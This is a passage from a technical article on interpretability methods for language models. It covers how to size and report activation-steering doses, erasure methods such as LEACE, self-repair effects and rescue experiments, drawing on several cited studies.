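|---|---|---|
| Norm of the whole hidden state | 100 | 20 |
| Change between matched prompts | 20 | 4 |
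| Mean difference between A and B prompts | 5 | 1 |
| Natural contrast along u | 5 | 1 |

An injected vector can be too large even when its norm matches that of the whole state. In the last-layer calculation of the previous section, even the unrelated direction w began to flip the answer at a dose of 100.

The reference may also be another injected vector. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa compared ten further ways of building a vector, they scaled every vector to the average length of their own concept vectors. This is a sound way to compare directions because it rules out length as the cause of any difference in the results. But it does not make the common length natural, since if the concept vectors are too long, all the vectors matched to them are too long as well.

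### The range of ordinary values

A range check limits the state after injection and does not need a unit. The experimenter records the coordinate h·u on many ordinary prompts, at the same layer and token position. A dose passes if the coordinate after injection lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of these values. Suppose the range in the running example is 5 to 15. Adding 12.5 to an erased state passes, but adding 20 fails, although 20 is a fifth of the state's norm.

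*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* applied this kind of check to whole vectors. It compared each edited state with the original by cosine and norm ratio, using the variation between ordinary trials as the natural range. The norm ratios stayed within 0.91 to 1.10, inside the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. The paper reports cosines above 0.99 and describes these as well within the natural range too, but that range started at 0.997. A cosine of 0.992 would meet the reported bound and still fall below the natural range.

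A modified state can have a cosine of 0.997 with the original and still have moved far along one direction. Adding a vector of length 7.8 at right angles to a state of norm 100 gives that cosine. Along u, this length is about one and a half natural contrasts. Along a direction where ordinary states vary by only 1 unit, the same vector would put the coordinate far outside its normal range, and the state would still pass the whole-vector check. The check therefore has to include the coordinate that the experimenter changes.

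Checking each coordinate separately can also miss strange combinations of ordinary values. A hidden state might have normal values for both "the city is Paris" and "the country is Italy", even though hardly any prompt produces the two together. The result depends on the sample too, because pooling many unrelated tasks can widen the range so much that almost any dose passes.

### Should the norm be restored after the injection?

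Some methods rescale the state to its original norm after adding a vector, on the theory that a state's direction carries its content and its length should not change. Aparin and Gaintseva tested both parts of this theory on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using one truthfulness dataset, one toxicity dataset and two sentiment datasets.

The experiments supported the first half well. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, linear probes trained on the raw states were 81.6% accurate, compared with 81.1% for probes trained on the same states scaled to length 1 and 53.8% for probes trained on the norm alone. Across all models and datasets, scaling the states to length 1 changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the norm alone gave between 45% and 58%, where guessing gives about 50%. The result covers only these concepts, but it held even in Gemma-2-9B, whose norms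 vary widely.

This has a consequence for the unit of dose. If the content lies in the direction, the relevant quantity is the coordinate divided by the norm, h·u/‖h‖, which is the cosine between the state and u. Two A prompts with the same cosine of 0.125 but with norms of 100 and 200 have coordinates of 12.5 and 25. A fixed dose of 12.5 restores the first after erasure and only half restores the second. In models with widely varying norms, the experimenter can instead aim for a cosine γ on every token. Aparin and Gaintseva derive the dose that reaches it:

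α = r · (γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

where r is the state's norm before the injection and c is its cosine with u. After erasure c is 0, and the formula reduces to rγ/√(1 − γ²). With r = 99.2 and γ = 0.125, it returns the familiar dose of 12.5.

To test the second half of the theory, they compared six ways of steering. Two add a vector with a fixed coefficient, and one of these also restores the norm. A third uses the formula above to reach the same cosine on every token and lets the norm grow. The other three rotate the state, either by a fixed angle or to a fixed cosine, and one of these also rescales it. They applied each method to every generated token at 75% of the model's depth.

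Restoring the norm after adding a vector with a fixed coefficient made little difference. Restoring it after adding a vector to reach a fixed cosine made the text much worse at high strength. In that case, restoring the norm gives exactly the same state as rotating to that cosine, and the rotated states led to higher perplexity and lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It is unclear why rescaling matters in one case and hardly at all in the other, since it leaves the state's direction unchanged in both. Keeping the norm constant also didn't guarantee good text. Rotation by a fixed angle preserves the norm too, but at high strength it was far more damaging than fixed-coefficient addition with the norm restored.

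Their results for rotation to a fixed cosine show where the norm begins to matter. In this table, perplexity is relative to the unsteered model, and the second column gives the dose that would reach each cosine from the erased state in the running example.

| Target cosine | Dose in natural contrasts | Change in concept score at original norm (percentage points) | Perplexity ratio at original norm | Perplexity ratio with norm 20% longer |
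|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | +1.6 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | +6.0 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | +6.7 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 19.4 | +3.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

At a cosine of 0.1, it makes almost no difference whether the norm is restored or exceeded. At 0.7, the longer state does clearly better, with perplexity at 83 times its normal value instead of 152 times, but the model is hardly more usable. The concept score is also lower at 0.7 than at 0.3. In this experiment, the choice of norm mattered most at doses that damaged the text under either choice.

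A rescue at natural size needs the correction even less, because adding 12.5 along u to the erased state brings its norm from 99.2 back to 100, its value before erasure. For larger doses, restoring the norm changes the dose. If the experimenter adds 100 and then shrinks the state to its previous norm, the coordinate along u falls to about 70, and everything else in the state shrinks in the same proportion.

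### Why no dose makes the state fully natural

Even a vector of natural size usually produces a hidden state that no prompt could have produced. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this for steering. The core of the argument is that a prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the possible prompts are countable, meaning they could be written out as a list. The hidden states they produce at a given layer are countable too, as are the differences between those states. A vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, has probability zero of equaling any of these differences. Adding it to a state produced by a prompt therefore almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces.

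The theorem for random vectors covers the harder case in which the experimenter adds the vector at every position, so that earlier steered states influence later ones. It assumes smooth activation functions and randomly initialised parameters. It extends to trained models because, by an earlier result, different prompts almost surely keep different hidden states through training. Another theorem covers mean differences if each average includes at least two prompts. This condition makes sense because the difference between two single states, added to the second, gives the first exactly. The paper also shows that if someone designs a vector to match a reachable state at one token, the two states almost surely diverge at the next.

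The same counting argument applies to a rescue along u. Restoring the original coordinate returns the original state, which is reachable. At most countably many other doses could also give reachable states, but any interval contains uncountably many doses, so nearly every other dose gives an unreachable state.

Mishra and colleagues checked the claim on three small models with an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until the hidden state matches. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, so steering had not moved the state towards some other prompt. They also gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct up to 64 examples of complying with harmful requests, which can have the same effect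 on behaviour as steering against refusal. The model began to comply, but its hidden states moved further from the steered ones.

The theorem holds whether the vector has length 0.001 or 1,000. It rules out exact matches between steered and reachable states but does not limit how close they can be, a question that Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. (It also assumes exact arithmetic, although their experiments gave the same result in a model with 4-bit weights.) Reachability therefore cannot be used to test whether a vector's size is natural. Controlling the dose limits how far the steered state is from ordinary states, but does not make it an ordinary state.

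Factors other than distance also affect how the model responds. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated the part of steered states at right angles to the concept by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, while keeping the norm and the cosine with the concept fixed. Perplexity rose by a further 22%. Rotations towards the directions in which states vary most raised it by 32% to 43%, compared with 15% to 21% for random directions. These ranges come from only two settings each, but they suggest that the harm done by a change of a given length can depend on its direction.

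### Choosing and reporting a unit

The natural contrast is the best primary unit for a rescue, with the fraction of the norm and the observed range as checks on it. An experimenter can obtain all three from one set of measurements:

1. Fix the layer and token position, and collect hidden states there on prompts that played no part in building u. The prompts should call for different answers and otherwise be as similar as possible.
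2. Scale u to length 1 and compute h·u for every state. Record the average for each answer, the natural contrast with its spread across prompts, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. If norms vary widely, do the same for h·u/‖h‖.
3. Choose the doses from these figures before looking at any rescued answer.
4. Report each dose as a length, as a number of natural contrasts and as a fraction of the state's norm. Give the coordinate after the injection as well, and whether it lies in the observed range.
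5. State whether the norm was restored. If so, compute the final coordinate after the rescaling.
6. For any vector described as norm-matched, name the reference and give its length.
7. Measure everything again for each new layer, position or model.

In the running example, the report for a full rescue of an A prompt would give a dose of 12.5, which is 2.5 natural contrasts and 13% of the erased state's norm. It would also give a final coordinate of 12.5, which is inside the range of 5 to 15. The dose is larger than one natural contrast, even though it restores the original state, because erasure had moved the coordinate to 0, well below its value for either answer.

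## How large a change is the erasure that the rescue has to undo?

Setting the coordinate along u to zero moves the hidden state much further than an ordinary change of answer does, and the rescue has to move it back the same distance. The experimenter therefore needs to know the size of the erasure before interpreting the rescue.

### A signed scale for erasures

Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement of an activation on one scale. Take a prompt x and a partner x′ that differs only in what makes the other answer correct, and let a(x) and a(x′) be the values that one direction takes on them. The midpoint and the contrast are

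m = (a(x) + a(x′)) / 2

Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

If the experimenter replaces a(x) with some value v, the dose is

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of λ = +1 leaves the prompt's own value along the direction unchanged. A dose of 0 moves it to the midpoint, which favours neither answer, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Doses outside this range push the value past the prompt's own (above +1) or past the partner's (below −1). One natural contrast, the unit used in the previous section, equals two units of λ.

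In the running example, m is 10, and Δ is −5 for an A prompt and +5 for a B prompt. The margin changes by 0.4 per unit of the coordinate, and one unit of λ is 2.5 units of the coordinate, so the margin of the correct answer happens to equal λ.

| Coordinate along u after the intervention | λ and margin on an A prompt | λ and margin on a B prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Own value (12.5 or 7.5) | +1 | +1 |
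| Midpoint (10) | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value (7.5 or 12.5) | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −4 | +4 |

Zeroing u puts an A prompt four times as far past the midpoint as an ordinary B prompt, and it makes a B prompt look like an extreme case of B. Neither state becomes neutral because u has a shared value of about 10 on every prompt, and zeroing deletes this along with the 2.5 that depends on the answer.

### A rescue with no information about the answer

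Suppose the experimenter zeroes the coordinate and then adds 10u to every prompt, regardless of which answer is correct. The clean margin is 1. On an A prompt the margin rises from −4 to 0, for a recovery of 0.8. On a B prompt it falls from 4 to 0, for a recovery of (0 − 4)/(1 − 4), or 1.33. The average over equal numbers of A and B prompts is 1.07, about what a complete rescue would score, even though the model ends up with no preference between the answers. All of the recovery comes from repairing damage that the erasure did.

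Replacing the coordinate with the midpoint avoids this. Both margins then fall from 1 to 0, and a full rescue needs +2.5 on an A prompt and −2.5 on a B prompt. A constant vector helps one kind of prompt as much as it hurts the other, so its average recovery is zero. Ahmad and colleagues state a more general rule for components that respond linearly. Any fixed replacement value, whether zero, a mean or a constant steering vector, gives later components the same input from that direction for both answers. It can remove a difference between the answers or shift both together, but it cannot create one.

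This protection depends on testing prompts with both answers. If the answer to every test prompt is A, adding a constant 2.5u after midpoint erasure rescues all of them, and the experiment cannot distinguish a vector that carries the answer from a general push towards A.

### Zero, the mean and LEACE

Experimenters rarely have a matched partner for every prompt, so they usually replace the coordinate with zero, with an average over many prompts, or with the value from a randomly chosen prompt. Ahmad and colleagues calculate the dose λ that each method gives. Zeroing gives λ = 2m/Δ, which is neutral only if the midpoint m is zero. Using the mean is neutral on average if the reference prompts are balanced between the answers. With random donors from a balanced set of similar prompts, the dose is close to a coin flip between +1, which changes nothing, and −1, which swaps the answer.

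Mean replacement can still give large doses on single pairs. The largest measured dose had a size of 5.1, far outside the natural range of −1 to +1. But λ can exaggerate the size of the change, because it divides by the contrast of the individual pair. Suppose one A prompt has the value 9.2 and its partner 8.8. Replacing 9.2 with the overall mean of 10 gives λ = 5, although the coordinate has moved by only 0.8, about a sixth of the usual natural contrast. λ is large here because the two prompts barely differ along the direction. Experimenters should therefore report the distance moved as well as λ.

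LEACE (for "least-squares concept erasure") extends mean replacement to whole hidden states. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, first prove that no linear classifier can predict a label from a set of states better than a constant guess if and only if the average state is the same for every label. Many erasures satisfy this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the states least, measured by the average squared distance. For a distinction with two values, their formula reduces to

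h_erased = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the average of all states, δ is the average A state minus the average B state, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together (the formula assumes that Σ has an inverse). The fraction estimates how far the state lies towards A. It averages ½ on A prompts and −½ on B prompts if the two are equally common, so LEACE moves the average state of each group by half of δ and the two averages meet at μ. In the running example, with u along δ, this is a move of 2.5 to a coordinate of 10. Individual states do not all land exactly on 10, because LEACE keeps variation along u that is unrelated to the answer.

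By the theorem, zeroing and mean replacement hide the answer equally well from a linear probe, because adding the same constant to every state does not affect whether the group averages are equal. They differ only in the size of the change. In the running example, zeroing moves the state by 12.5 on A prompts and 7.5 on B prompts, for a root-mean-square change of 10.3, compared with 2.5 for mean replacement. About 94% of the squared change from zeroing comes from deleting the shared value of 10. This extra change can disrupt the later layers, even though a probe refitted to the erased states would not detect it.

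Belrose and colleagues measured how much a less careful erasure harms a model's predictions. They removed information about parts of speech from the input to every layer and recorded the model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B's loss was 0.69 before the intervention and did not change when they deleted random subspaces of the same dimension. With LEACE it rose to 1.73. With SAL, an older method that lacks the constant term and ignores correlations between coordinates, it rose to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a baseline that uses only how common each token is. They conclude that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech. Because SAL differs from LEACE in both respects, the result does not isolate the effect of the missing constant. LEACE also raised the loss of three of the four Pythia models above the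 corresponding baseline.

The choice of erasure method can also change which layer seems to matter most. Belrose and colleagues used two methods to erase the same information from BERT, a model that predicts missing words, one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 11. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a probe, deletes its direction and repeats, removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. A rescue experiment based on the INLP result would have targeted layer 6 instead of layer 11.

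### How other components respond to an erasure

When experimenters delete a component, others often appear to compensate, which is called self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues used their dose scale to test whether the compensating components react to the deletion or were already active before it. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner with a different attribute of the same type. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs.

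In each model they identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that supported the correct verdict. They then selected other directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. To measure the contribution E of one such direction, they replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner prompt and recorded how much the margin of the correct verdict fell. They repeated this with the core held at different doses. Within the natural range, the contribution changed roughly along a straight line:

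E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γ describes how that contribution changes with the core. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the correct answer more strongly the more the core favours it. When an erasure weakens the core, this opposition also weakens, and the counterweight may begin to support the correct answer. It then looks like a backup that switches on after damage, although it follows the same rule before and after the erasure.

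Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The proportion applies only to directions chosen for their vocabulary. Even with a reliable slope, the line could fit poorly. When true and false statements shared one intercept, it explained less than 12% of the variation for four of the 68. Separate intercepts fitted better.

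The lines were fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then tested at +½ and −½, where their predictions had an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. The paper acknowledges that this shows the response is smooth and nearly straight inside the range, but that other smooth curves might fit as well. Beyond −1 the responses levelled off, and only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines. The law therefore gives little guidance about an erasure that lands at −4.

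The experiment also shows that a natural-size change may not be enough to flip an answer. Giving the core its value from the partner prompt, a dose of −1, removed between 53% and 57% of the total margin, but all four models still favoured the correct verdict on average. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the average verdict flipped only at a dose between −1 and −3. An experimenter who wants the answer to fail clearly before attempting a rescue may therefore choose an erasure outside the natural range.

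### What counterweights do to a recovery score

Suppose that in the running example the direction u contributes 1.25λ to the margin of the correct answer and a counterweight in a later layer contributes −0.25λ, so that together they give λ, the same margin as before. Zeroing u on an A prompt takes λ from +1 to −4, so the direct contribution falls from 1.25 to −5 while the counterweight rises from −0.25 to +1. The margin falls by 5, which underestimates the direct effect of 6.25.

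If the rescue restores the coordinate where the erasure removed it, the counterweight returns to −0.25 and the margin to 1. As long as every response is linear, counterweights reduce the drop and the restored amount by the same factor, so the recovery ratio stays the same.

The ratio does change if the experimenter adds the rescue vector after the counterweight's layer. The direct contribution returns to 1.25, but the counterweight has already responded to the erased state and stays at +1. The margin ends at 2.25, for a recovery of 1.25, even though the vector had exactly the right size. In Gemma, for example, the core neurons lie in layers 28 and 33 and the strongest counterweight in layer 38. A vector added in layer 40 would not change that counterweight's response to the erasure.

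Such effects can be substantial. With Gemma's core at −1, the layer-38 counterweight alone restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. In Llama, the strongest counterweight accounted for less than 2% of the remaining margin on true statements. Qwen's still opposed the correct verdict at that dose, but its contribution had risen from about −2.9 to −0.5, so it too would inflate the score of a rescue added after its layer. An experimenter can avoid the problem by erasing and rescuing at the same place, or by measuring the counterweights in both conditions.

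Normalisation can also produce apparent compensation, because shrinking the hidden state increases the relative weight of everything left in it. For three prominent counterweights, Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution. They caution that they tested only swaps between natural values, and that the result does not carry over to deletions, which are more likely to shrink the state.

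### Did the erasure remove the content?

A large erasure can also leave the content in place. As the opening section described, Jiang's refitted probes still recovered the variable after the removal of a single direction. A rescue may therefore only repair the disruption caused by zeroing, and even checking the final answer would not reveal this. Suppose the state holds a second copy of the answer in another direction, and a later layer could read that copy but malfunctions when the coordinate along u drops from 10 to 0. Adding the constant 10u gets the layer working again, and the model answers both A and B prompts correctly. The rescue vector would carry no information about the answer, which the model would be reading from the second copy.

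A probe refitted to the erased states detects the surviving copy. Erasing more directions can remove it, but this makes the intervention larger, so Jiang compared each erased subspace with a random one of the same dimension as a control. On average, a random subspace of k dimensions in a space of d dimensions contains k/d of a state's squared length. In his small models, whose states have 128 coordinates, deleting 32 random directions removes about a quarter of the squared length, and deleting 100 removes about 78%.

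The results for a transformer tracking open brackets show why the dimension matters:

| Directions deleted | Accuracy lost, probe directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The losses are fractions of the model's accuracy above chance. At 32 directions, nearly all of the damage is specific to the probe's subspace. At 100 directions, a random deletion does more than half as much damage as deleting the probe's subspace, so the larger drop is weaker evidence about the content. Deleting 32 random directions removed about a quarter of the states' squared length but almost none of the model's accuracy, so the size of a deletion is a poor guide to the harm it does.

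A small drop in accuracy after deleting one direction can also be misleading. Jiang also trained five architectures to track whether a string contained an odd number of ones and to combine a series of permutations. Deleting one probe direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would suggest that the models did not need the variable. Deleting the whole subspace reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces reduced it by less than 4%. After a single-direction erasure, a rescue would have had almost no lost accuracy to restore, so the denominator of the recovery ratio would have been close to zero.

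The same method can show that a model does not need some of the content a probe can read. In one training run of Mamba, an architecture without attention, deleting 23 directions left a fresh probe at 51.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and the model solved the task as well as before. In the larger pretrained models, however, only four of 16 runs reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions, so their accuracy losses are lower bounds on the losses from complete erasure. Linear probes also cannot rule out content that the model stores nonlinearly.

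A random control becomes uninformative when the erasure is too large. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) removed information about grammatical relations from BERT. INLP used 779 projections and reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, but the same number of random projections reduced it to 4.7%. The standard base version has only 768 coordinates, so if the paper used that version, 779 random directions would cover the entire space and the control would delete everything. Mean Projection, which despite its name projects out differences between group averages and does not substitute the mean, needed only 41 directions. It left accuracy at 79.5%, against 94.0% for its random control, which is much clearer evidence that the choice of directions mattered.

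### Adding back exactly what was removed

The trivial rescue adds the erased component back to the same hidden state, which restores the original state by arithmetic. This holds for any direction u, including a random one, and for any size of erasure, so a recovery of 1 from this rescue provides no evidence about what u represents.

The trivial rescue is still a useful check of the code, because it fails if the experimenter reads a coordinate from one tensor and writes it to another, which would not rebuild the original state. Jiang describes an easy way to make this mistake in Mamba, where a block returns its own output separately from the residual stream that entered it, and only their sum is the state after the block. An experimenter who stores the incoming stream alone has a vector from one block too early. That vector differed from the correct state by 31% in the middle of the network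 and by more than 90% at either end. A similar mistake is possible in some transformer software, because the last entry in its list of hidden states has already passed through the final normalisation.

The experimenter has to change something between removal and return, such as the place, to learn about the model. Foo and Lee's scalar rescue, described in the opening section, does this by adding the final position's coordinate back at every position, so most positions receive a value that is not their own.

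At the final position, however, the scalar rescue nearly restores the original state. It adds back that position's own coordinate along u, so the only difference comes from the rescaling after erasure. In the running example, erasure leaves a state of norm 99.2, rescaling stretches it to 100, and adding 12.5u gives a state that differs from the original by less than 1% of its norm. The refusal margin is also read at this position, so part of the recovery could come from a nearly exact restoration at the position that matters most. Repeating the rescue at the final position alone, and then at all the other positions, would separate the final position's contribution from the rest.

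The experimenter can also change where the restored value comes from. A vector estimated on other prompts won't exactly reproduce the original state. If the average coordinate on A prompts is 12.5 and a new A prompt had a value of 14, adding 12.5 after zeroing leaves it 1.5 short. If the rescue still succeeds, it shows that a typical value works across prompts, which is a broader claim than restoring each prompt's own value would support. Foo and Lee measured their rescue on harmful requests, so it would be useful to compare it with a rescue that uses the average coordinate of other harmful requests. If that worked equally well, using the individual values would add nothing.

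An estimated vector raises a different problem. The experimenter uses the correct answer to decide whether a prompt gets the A vector or the B vector, so the information comes from outside the erased state. A successful rescue shows that the model can use the content in this form, but the model may have relied on something else before the erasure.

The most direct way to restore erased information is to supply the correct labels. After erasing grammatical information from BERT, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the true labels to the erased states and measured word-prediction accuracy again. For grammatical relations, it reached 96.8% after Mean Projection and 87.1% after INLP. They attribute the difference to other information that INLP had destroyed and the labels could not replace. Comparing erasures in this way is a good use of a rescue.

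The size of the recovery is much harder to interpret. Adding the labels required changing the model's structure, and with the changed structure, the states erased by Mean Projection gave an accuracy of only 0.2%, compared with 79.5% in the original test. The labels raised accuracy by more than 96 points, although the erasure had lowered it by fewer than 15 in the original test. The final accuracy also exceeded the intact model's 94.1%. Most of the recovery must have come from undoing the effect of the changed structure, so the score is weak evidence of how much grammatical information the intact model had been using.

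## Do injections still work at natural size, and do they beat other vectors of the same size?

When an injected vector restores an answer, the cause may be its content, its length, or a property it shares with many other vectors. Two tests help distinguish these causes, and a vector can pass either one while failing the other. The first shrinks the vector to natural size to check whether the effect depends on its length, and the second replaces it with other vectors of the same length to check whether the effect depends on its direction.

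### Function vectors at two sizes

Shih and colleagues ran both tests on function vectors, which are averages of selected attention heads' outputs. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten worked examples and then a query. The shuffled version of a prompt paired the example outputs with the wrong inputs, so it no longer demonstrated the task. Like erasure in a rescue experiment, shuffling removes the content that the injection then has to supply.

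To build a vector, they took each head's average output on correct prompts, inserted it into a shuffled prompt, and looked for the heads that most raised the probability of the right answer. They kept three heads in Qwen and one in Llama, and averaged the outputs over 45 correct prompts. They used separate prompts to choose where to add the vector and how strongly, and settled on a coefficient of 15 after layer 7 in Qwen and 10 after layer 8 in Llama. They then added it at the last token of 64 new shuffled prompts per model.

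The score is based on the margin of the right answer over one alternative:

effect = (average gain in margin from the intervention) / (average gain from the reference)

The reference replaces the last token's state with the corresponding state from the correct prompt, at the injection layer and every later layer. Since this includes the last layer, the model's prediction for the first answer token must match its prediction on the correct prompt. The reference therefore succeeds largely by construction, like the trivial rescue, and serves only to set the scale. It raised the margin by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, and the right answer beat the alternative on all 64 prompts in both models.

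At the chosen strengths, the function vectors produced 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Their lengths were 210.8 and 20.2, about 77 and 26 times the median change between the shuffled and correct states at the same place (2.74 and 0.78). When Shih and colleagues scaled the vector on each prompt to the length of that prompt's natural change, the effect fell to 0.7% in Qwen and 1.7% in Llama, and neither differed reliably from zero. Replacing the state once, at the injection layer, with the exact state from the correct prompt gave 1.4% in Qwen and −1.5% in Llama.

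The effect at natural size is tiny, roughly as expected if the effect is proportional to the vector's length. In Qwen, a vector about 77 times shorter had an effect about 75 times smaller. In Llama, a vector 26 times shorter had an effect about 50 times smaller, but the estimate at natural size is too uncertain to rule out proportionality. The results therefore show no sign of a threshold that the shorter vector failed to reach. At natural size, the vector moves Qwen's margin in the right direction by an estimated 0.03 or so, compared with 4.41 for the reference.

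The one-layer replacement made almost no difference, and this needs a different explanation because the change has the natural size and direction by definition. It supplies everything the correct prompt had produced at that position by that layer. Most likely, the information that decides the answer had not arrived yet. All four heads that supplied the function vectors are in layers after the injection, where they can still read the shuffled demonstrations at earlier positions.

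If so, the ratios of 77 and 26 compare the vector with a change that carries little of the relevant content. The selected heads' average output may be a fairer unit, but the vectors are far too large by that standard too. Coefficients of 15 and 10 add 15 and 10 times that output, several layers before the heads would produce it.

Shih and colleagues draw a narrow conclusion. They selected one task and one layer per model because steering worked well there, and they edited only the last token. Their result counts against the idea that these vectors recreate the state the model naturally reaches at that layer and token. A task state could still exist at other positions, across several layers, or later in the network. They also chose the strength to get a strong effect, not to find the smallest dose that worked, so vectors well below 77 or 26 times the natural change might have been enough.

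### How the large vectors acted

The scoring makes it unlikely that a vector this long forces the answer by the direct path to the logits. The alternative came from the same set of outputs as the right answer (in Qwen, both were past-tense verbs), and the vector was the same on every prompt. A fixed push towards certain words would therefore raise the right answer on some prompts and the alternative on others. In a supplementary test, adding the vector only after the last layer had effects of −0.03 in Qwen and 0.06 in Llama, both compatible with zero. Shih and colleagues do not rely on this test, because another of its controls missed a preset numerical tolerance. The large vectors seem to work by changing what later layers do with the prompt.

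Shih and colleagues then tested whether those layers turn the vector into an ordinary representation of the task. They added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had built its own task state in between, the effect should have survived. They used seven effective vectors per model, drawn from four tasks. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. This suggests that the answer depends on the vector staying present through most of the network. However, if the layers in between have partly cancelled the vector, subtracting its full length leaves a push in the opposite direction, which could hide a modest task state.

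Another follow-up used pairs of prompts that set the same task but reversed which of two arbitrary labels was correct. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. The part of the steering effect that depended on the assignment was negative in both models (−0.32 and −0.25), so steering pushed against the correct label, whereas a vector that encoded "give the correct answer" would have favoured it. Another part of the effect stayed with the same label under both assignments.

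### A natural-size change that works

Natural-size changes can have large effects at other places in the network. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of one factual relation, such as country to capital, before each query. They used 34 such relations. As in the function-vector test, a corrupted version of the prompt broke the link between inputs and outputs.

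They worked at layer 30 of 32 and looked for the directions in which the hidden state varies together with the answer. To find them, they computed the cross-covariance between the states at the last token and the unembedding vectors of the correct answers' first tokens. They kept the leading directions that accounted for 98% of it, which came to 73 out of 4,096. With P as the projection onto these directions, the intervention is

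h_new = h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted)

The formula has no coefficient to choose. Within the 73 directions, each state moves exactly as far as the clean prompt would have moved it.

Accuracy was 40.0% for the corrupted baseline and 66.0% for the clean prompt. Replacing the whole state raised accuracy from the baseline to 65.5%. Changing only the 73 directions raised it to 60.5%, which closed 78.8% of the gap, while changing only the other 4,023 left it at 40.0%. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing 45 of the 3,584 directions closed 83.7% of the gap, and changing all the others lowered accuracy from 32.5% to 21.0%.

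The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference from Shih and colleagues' results. Tang and colleagues also tried replacing the whole state at every layer of Llama. This had almost no effect from layer 0 to layer 14, some effect from about layer 15, and a steeply growing effect after layer 21. Shih and colleagues made their one-layer replacement at layer 8 of a closely related model, well inside the ineffective range. Neither experiment tested a natural-size function vector at a late layer, so it is unclear whether function vectors always need to be large or only needed to be large where Shih and colleagues added them.

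By layer 30, a model with a clean prompt has probably computed its answer, and the subspace comes from the unembedding vectors of answers. The 73 directions may therefore carry "Paris" as a finished answer more than they carry the relation "capital of". Tang and colleagues also took an entity that occurs in two relations, ran the model on one relation, and injected the state from the other. The prediction often switched to the second relation, but this would happen whether the injection carried the relation or the finished answer. An experimenter could separate the two by taking the clean state from a different query about the same relation. A France prompt that receives the state from an Italy prompt should still produce "Paris" if the injection carries the relation, but "Rome" if it carries the finished answer.

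The gap between the subspace and the remaining directions was also smaller in another experiment than 78.8% against 0%. Tang and colleagues started from a prompt without examples and added the change that the examples would have caused. The part of this change inside the subspace gave 51% accuracy with one example and about 66% with four or more. The part outside it gave 39% with one example and 58% with twelve. They conclude that the subspace carries most, but not all, of the recoverable signal.

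The effect was weaker for a more abstract rule. When only the outputs in the examples showed whether to translate into French or Spanish, 92 directions closed 40.5% of the gap, while replacing the whole state closed 72.0%.

To show that the choice of directions matters, Tang and colleagues repeated the switch between relations with other subspaces of the same dimension. The learned subspace redirected 58.8% of predictions, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace, 3.3% for one from an unrelated task and 2.5% with no intervention. However, using subspaces of the same dimension does not make the changes the same size. A random subspace of 73 out of 4,096 dimensions typically keeps only about 13% of a change's length, and the learned subspace probably keeps much more because it contains the directions in which states vary with the answer. A fair comparison would scale up the change in the random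 subspace until both changes were equally long.

They did match norms in a test with noise. On queries the model had answered correctly, they added random noise inside the subspace, outside it, or in all directions. At about twice the norm of the state, noise inside the subspace reduced accuracy to just above 20%, while the other two kinds left it at roughly two thirds. Direction clearly matters here, but the test measured how noise damages an answer, not whether an injection can restore one, and the noise was far larger than any natural change.

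### The same length in other directions

Shih and colleagues scaled four other vectors to the length of the function vector and added each at the same place. The table gives effects relative to the reference, with 95% intervals.

| Vector added | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for this task | 0.54 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.82 (0.60 to 1.08) |
| Function vector for another task | 0.67 (0.51 to 0.84) | −0.03 (−0.27 to 0.19) |
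| This prompt's own change from shuffled to correct | 0.61 (0.39 to 0.86) | −0.10 (−0.33 to 0.09) |
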